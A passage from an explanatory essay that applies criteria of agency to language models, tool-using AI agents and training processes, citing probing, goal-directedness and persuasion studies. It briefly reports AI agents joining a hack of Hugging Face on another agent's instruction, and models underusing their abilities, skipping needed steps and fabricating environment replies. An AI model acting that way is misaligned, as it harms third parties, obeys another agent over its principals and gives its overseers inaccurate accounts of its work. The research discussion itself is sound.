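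This rule is vague in places. For example, an infant will become able to plan without anyone adding anything, but it is unclear whether growth counts as removing an obstacle. Even so, defining agency by capacity gives better results than defining it by actual influence in all the human cases considered here. For most purposes, it is probably best to define agency by capacity, report the profile, and state any threshold separately. An engineer and a judge can then agree on every entry in a heating controller's profile, even if only the engineer calls it an agent.

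## Applying the criteria to language models and AI agents

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for each word, or part of a word, that could come next. In the first stage of training, engineers adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a huge collection of human writing well. Developers then train this "base" model further, for example to follow instructions and, by reinforcement learning, to solve mathematics and programming problems (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

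People who ask whether "the AI" is an agent could mean any of three systems:

- The text model is a base model that does nothing but continue text.
- The tool-using system is the same model after reinforcement learning, with tools and a memory. The industry calls this an AI agent, whether or not it deserves the name.
- The training process is the procedure that produced the model's weights.

### The model and the software around it

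*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a tool-using system works. Suppose somebody asks such a system to book a train. A program called the runtime puts the request, a list of tools and any saved notes into a single text and passes it to the model. The model writes a reply, which may include a command to search for trains to Leeds on Friday. The runtime recognises the command, runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. The cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it.

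The model only produces text, while the runtime usually determines which tools exist, which commands need a person's permission, what to keep in memory and when to abandon a task. The paper calls this division between model and runtime the "Cartesian cut", though unlike Descartes's mind and body, both sides are software. An animal has no such division, because the parts of its brain that predict, remember and control the muscles affect each other directly, without putting anything into words.

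The runtime belongs inside the boundary for most purposes. The model can't pursue a task for hours without a memory and something to carry out its commands. Small changes to the runtime, such as a different format for the model's notes, can also noticeably change what the system does. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) similarly attributes any agency to the whole AI system and not to the computer that runs it, just as we attribute choices to a person and not to her brain.

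The division between model and runtime can also move. Engineers used to write rules into the runtime for when to call a tool, when to stop and how to recover from errors. When developers train a model on the results of long sequences of tool use, the model learns these things instead. Some companies also sell the model and runtime as one product, so their customers never see the division.

All three systems are embedded on the weak reading while running, since they use electricity, give off heat and exchange information with their surroundings. None is embedded on the strong reading, because none builds or repairs its own hardware.

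### Predicting text and predicting the effects of actions

The text model certainly predicts. Its training reduces its average surprise at the next word, in the free energy principle's sense of "surprise". Levine shows that

average surprise = unpredictability of human writing + divergence of the model from human writing

Training can reduce only the last term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence.

But the second criterion requires a system to predict the effects of its own actions. During this first stage of training, the model's guesses have no effect on the text, because somebody has already written the next word. The model learns what tends to follow certain words when a person writes them, which can differ from what would follow if the model wrote them. Levine gives the example of smoke, which is evidence of a fire if we see it, but not if we produce it with a smoke machine. Similarly, a model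 might learn from internet forums that a certain command usually fixes a computer, when it does so only because the people who type it have already diagnosed the fault.

A text model can still learn about the effects of actions. People constantly write about what they did and what happened next, so knowing how actions lead to results should help a model predict their writing. "The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI" accepts that such records are a powerful starting point, but warns that a model trained only on them may describe a plan fluently and still misjudge whether it will work with a particular tool. A small error can also lead to a situation that the records don't cover, where further errors are more likely. Training on the results of the model's own actions reduces these problems.

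Arghal and colleagues looked for plans inside GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid. They trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. The probe predicted all ten at once so that it couldn't work out later moves from its own earlier guesses. Using activity from after the model had reasoned in writing, the probe identified the next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Activity from before the reasoning worked better for longer plans, and with it the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance. The model's activity therefore contains some information about moves several steps ahead, though the probe could not recover much of it.

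The highest grade of prediction also requires these internal states to cause the choice of move. In experiments they describe as preliminary, Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity as if the player or the target had moved. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once. Altering every layer is close to showing the model a different grid, so the result is weak evidence that the model compares the results of possible moves.

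*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests models on a harder problem, planning actions that will lead somebody else to believe something. When the belief had to be false, each extra goal in a task multiplied Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success by about 0.41. At that rate, a model that passed 80 per cent of tasks would pass about 62 per cent with one more goal and 40 per cent with two. GPT-5 did well enough with three goals that the researchers added tasks with four and five, where its performance kept falling, but more slowly. Both models date from 2025, so these results are only weak evidence of the limits of models available at the end of 2026.

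Success at long and varied tasks is better evidence of prediction than fluent writing is. Richens and colleagues proved that a system that reliably succeeds at such tasks must have a predictive model encoded in its policy.

### What AI agents do

The first chatbots answered a question and stopped. Levine, writing in September 2026, describes their successors as able to browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. One measure of their ability is the time horizon, or how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that the system completes about half the time. On a set of software tasks, it rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026, doubling roughly every seven months, and faster recently.

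How much influence this gives a system depends on the baseline. Suppose the system completes a sixteen-hour task 50% of the time, and an older program would have completed it 1% of the time. The divergence is then about 2.3 bits. If the alternative was a programmer who would have succeeded 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.74 bits, and the system has made success less likely. A researcher comparing programs and an employer replacing staff could reach very different conclusions about the same system.

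AI agents don't always influence outcomes in the ways people want. In July 2026, hundreds of them took part in hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Levine reports that another AI agent, not a human, gave them this goal. The investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' written reasoning about how to carry out the attack.

A text model can influence the world only through those who use its text, but this influence can still be large. "The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI" points out that a system that only gives advice can affect what people believe and which options they consider. Training changes the model's weights and thereby affects everything the model later does. A model with random weights would produce gibberish, so nearly all of a trained model's influence depends on its training.

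### Can a model adapt if its weights are fixed?

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it. Kenton and colleagues argue that a trained policy with fixed weights generally fails the adaptation test and so is not an agent. They count its training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy if the effects of actions had been different.

This seems right for a program that sees only the current position in a game. If it has learned to press the left button for a reward and somebody swaps the buttons, it will keep pressing the left one forever. But a tool-using system can read a record of what it has done. Suppose somebody swaps two commands, so that "save" deletes a file and "delete" saves it. Once the system has lost a file, the loss is part of the text that the model reads next, and a competent model can adapt by using the other command,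 without any change to its weights.

The tool-using system's policy may not have changed either, if it is a fixed rule that takes the whole record as its input, but that shouldn't stop the system from being an agent unless it also rules out the mouse. Kenton and colleagues let their mouse learn from repeated trials before judging it, and one could describe the mouse, too, as following a fixed rule from everything it has ever sensed to its next move. Their claim is about trained policies in general, which leaves room for exceptions, and models that adapt within a conversation seem to be one.

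This kind of adaptation may not last beyond the conversation. If the system keeps no notes, it will probably use the old command in the next one and lose another file. If it does keep notes, the memory in the runtime is part of what adapts, which is another reason to include the runtime in the boundary.

A text model might also switch commands after reading the record, because people who have just lost a file tend to stop doing what lost it. To test whether the effect on the files influences the system's choice, an experimenter could present the record as the work of a clerk who never learns from his mistakes. A good text model should then write "save" again, since it predicts what the clerk would do and the most likely continuation is another lost file. A system that aims to keep the files should switch commands no matter who supposedly wrote the record.

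It isn't always clear how many agents a training process contains. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a part of the program called the actor chooses actions, and another part called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The algorithm of Kenton and colleagues finds two agents here, because the actor's goal is to choose the actions the critic rates highest and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. If the investigator leaves out the variables that separate them, the algorithm finds a single agent that pursues the reward.

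Levine warns that a system trained to maximise a reward often does not seek that reward after training, especially in unfamiliar surroundings. We therefore can't infer a system's goal just from the reward its developers used.

### How much of their ability do language models use?

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

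goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose the goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. A model could reach 18 cm if it used its full ability, but it actually reaches 17 cm, so it scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.67. A model that is worse at measuring might be able to reach only 16.5 cm. If it reaches that height, it scores 1, although its tower is lower.

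Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks with three to five blocks, running each model 30 times on each task:

- Information gathering: measure the blocks, with some error in each reading, and stack the two tallest.
- Cognitive effort: divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Planning and execution: build such towers, even though one action in five goes wrong at random and some updates contain an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
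- Combined task: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

They estimated each model's abilities by testing the steps separately, for instance by asking it only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well a model with those abilities could do on the whole task.

Most models did not use their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer readings of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, but a single reading of a block that size is typically wrong by about a centimetre. Averaging four readings of each block would have halved the error.

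Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to its full ability, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable about each model. The length of the text doesn't fully explain the low scores, because Gemini models usually did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation.

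A low score is still poor evidence that a model isn't an agent. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the instructions, and developers may have trained them to be brief or to finish quickly. A person who rushes a boring job is still an agent. The scores are also out of date, since all eight models were available by spring 2025. The researchers left out the reasoning models of the time because these often made up the environment's replies.

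In a 2026 study, Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on a grid where it needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions.

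Some of the model's mistakes seem to come from a wrong map of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the target. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map that a probe decoded from the model's activity. But many wrong moves would fit the map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them are equally good.

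*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. The final objective appeared in 58.5 per cent of Gemini's plans, 3.1 per cent of Claude's and 0.4 per cent of GPT-5.1's. It appeared more often in Gemini's plans as Gemini came closer to winning. Across all the models, turns with a plan that mentioned the objective gained an average of 5.2 territories, compared with 4.1 for other turns. But a player close to winning has more reason to mention the objective and may also gain territory more easily. A model can also pursue an objective without writing it down, so these counts are better evidence of how the models write than of what they aim at.

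*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a test of whether people and models give up a goal when a better one is available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. GPT-5 was more reluctant to switch than people were on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly less reluctant. People completed an average of 38.6 goals, Gemini 39.0 and GPT-5 36.7. Sticking to a goal can therefore reflect poor adaptation as well as determination, and a single score for goal-directedness can fail to distinguish the two.

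### Different verdicts on the three systems

The table applies the three criteria to each system, on the weak reading of embeddedness.

| | Text model | Tool-using system | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is inside the boundary | The weights and the program that runs them | The model, runtime, tools and memory | The weights, training data, scoring and the program that updates the weights |
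| Prediction | The next word | Text and, to some extent, the results of its own actions | How a small change to the weights would affect the score |
| Influence on outcomes | Through people or programs that use its text | Direct and sometimes large | Through the model it produces |
| Would it adapt? | Only as the writer it imitates would | Often, within a task or with the help of notes | Yes, until training ends |
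| Is it an agent? | Probably not | Yes, in a limited way, on tasks where it adapts | Yes for Kenton and colleagues, doubtful for Axio |

The training process is a difficult case because it adapts much better than it predicts. The usual method estimates whether a small increase in each weight would improve the score, then changes all the weights slightly in the directions that help. These estimates forecast only the effect of the next small step, not what the model will do after its release. The process therefore resembles natural selection, which also adapts without long-range prediction.

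Kenton and colleagues' test and Axio's criteria can therefore give opposite results. A game-playing program with fixed weights may choose between moves by working out their consequences, yet fail to adapt if the rules change. Its training process would adapt but hardly looks ahead. If one person calls an AI an agent because it plans and another disagrees because its weights are fixed, both may be describing the same program correctly but applying different criteria. They may also be thinking of different systems, such as a text model and a system that has just spent hours repairing software.

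### Arguments for and against agency in AI

List argues that AI systems can be intentional agents, meaning that they act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. He thinks we have good reason to believe a system has beliefs and goals if we can't adequately explain what it does without attributing them to it. For Dennett, being explicable in this way is what makes something an agent. List treats it only as evidence of agency, and compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

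One objection is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which produces likely words without believing anything, and that it may give different users inconsistent answers. List replies, following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that accurate beliefs may help a model predict words, just as an accurate map helps a traveller get from Prague to Toronto. Training a model to predict words can therefore produce accurate beliefs as a by-product. He also cites a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that found information about places and dates inside language models.

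This answer works well for beliefs but less well for desires. A text model may need a map of Canada to continue a travel story, but it doesn't need to want to go there. The case for desires is stronger for a tool-using system that changes its methods to reach the same result. Some people will object that such a system is only running an algorithm. List replies that a person is also a collection of cells, and describing the cells doesn't make it false that she went to the polls to vote.

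For free will, List also requires that the system have alternatives to choose from and that its intentional states cause its actions. A state causes an action in this sense if the system would not have acted that way without the state, and would still have acted that way in similar circumstances where the state was present. List doesn't claim that any present system meets all three conditions.

The Axio post *The Agency Criterion* argues instead that language models are not agents. It replies to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had compared language models with animal minds. According to the post, evolution produced agents because animals had to compete, cooperate and avoid fatal mistakes, whereas training produces models that write coherent text. These models imitate the strategies in human writing but have no preferences of their own and nothing at stake. It concludes that larger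 models should be more coherent but no closer to agency.

This argument is persuasive for the text model but weaker for a system trained on whether its actions succeed, because that training selects for results as well as coherence. The post's appeal to what is at stake also conflicts with *The Mechanics of Agency*, where Axio favours small learning programs as minimal agents, although they have no more at stake than a language model. Axio could require an agent to have something to lose, but that would add a criterion, close to the one Barandiaran and colleagues defend.

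Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. The best poker player can lose because of bad cards, and two systems can behave alike for different internal reasons. They therefore classify systems by how they process information. Class I systems react to their input without any memory. Class II systems have a memory but process their input by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes because of what the system has done:

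response = current rule applied to the input + noise

next rule = an update of the current rule, given the response

Only Class III systems can be agents, but not every Class III system is one. The paper's own examples of the class include an electronic component that adjusts its sensitivity to its recent activity.

Kagan and colleagues are right that watching a system is not enough to tell whether it is an agent, as Block's machine that looks up every answer also shows. But it is unclear which of their classes a language model with fixed weights belongs to. It belongs to Class II if we treat the conversation so far as memory to which the model applies a fixed rule, and to Class III if we treat the conversation as changing the rule by which the model responds to the next message. More generally, any Class III system becomes a Class II system if we count its current rule as part of its memory,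 because the method of updating the rule stays the same. The classes therefore seem to depend on how an observer divides rule from memory, even though Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on an observer's frame.

### Intentionality, rationality and explainability

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose three criteria of their own for agency in AI. They think the usual ones, autonomy and goal-directedness, are too crude. A robot may need no help on an orderly factory floor but a great deal in a crowded street, for instance, so a single scale of autonomy is misleading. Drawing on Davidson, they require

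1. intentionality: the system's actions are based on its own beliefs, desires or plans;
2. rationality: its decisions follow from its understanding of the world;
3. explainability: an observer can explain its actions as effects of these internal states.

Intentionality corresponds to Axio's criterion of intentional biasing, though it explicitly requires beliefs and desires. Rationality requires a model of the world, as Axio's second criterion does. Wilson and colleagues don't list embeddedness, and Axio has no criterion like explainability.

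Active inference programs meet the new criteria almost by design, because programmers write their beliefs and preferences as explicit probabilities that anyone can inspect. Wilson and colleagues say that when such a program behaves oddly, the fault lies in its beliefs, preferences or model, never in how it decides. The rationality criterion therefore excludes nothing for these programs. A language model is much harder to inspect, and "The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI" warns that its written reasoning may be a plausible story made up afterwards.

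If explainability requires that an observer be able to trace an action to its causes, a tool-using system could become an agent without changing, simply because researchers invented a better probe. If it requires only that such causes exist, it adds little to the standard theory of action, which already requires that an agent's beliefs and desires cause its actions. Requiring that an observer can trace the causes is sensible for a machine that people have to supervise, but it is less suitable for defining agency, since a person whose reasons nobody can work out is still acting.

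Wilson and colleagues measure agency using empowerment, the greatest amount of information a system's actions could carry about what it expects to observe next. If each of four actions leads to a different observation with certainty, empowerment is log₂(4) = 2 bits, and if all four lead to the same one, it is zero. They use it to distinguish versions of a simple program that chooses a path in a T-shaped maze with cheese and an electric shock. Giving a language model more tools should usually increase its empowerment. But empowerment measures how much influence a system could have, not what it aims at, so a program that picked its tools at random could have the same score as one that picked them to achieve a goal.
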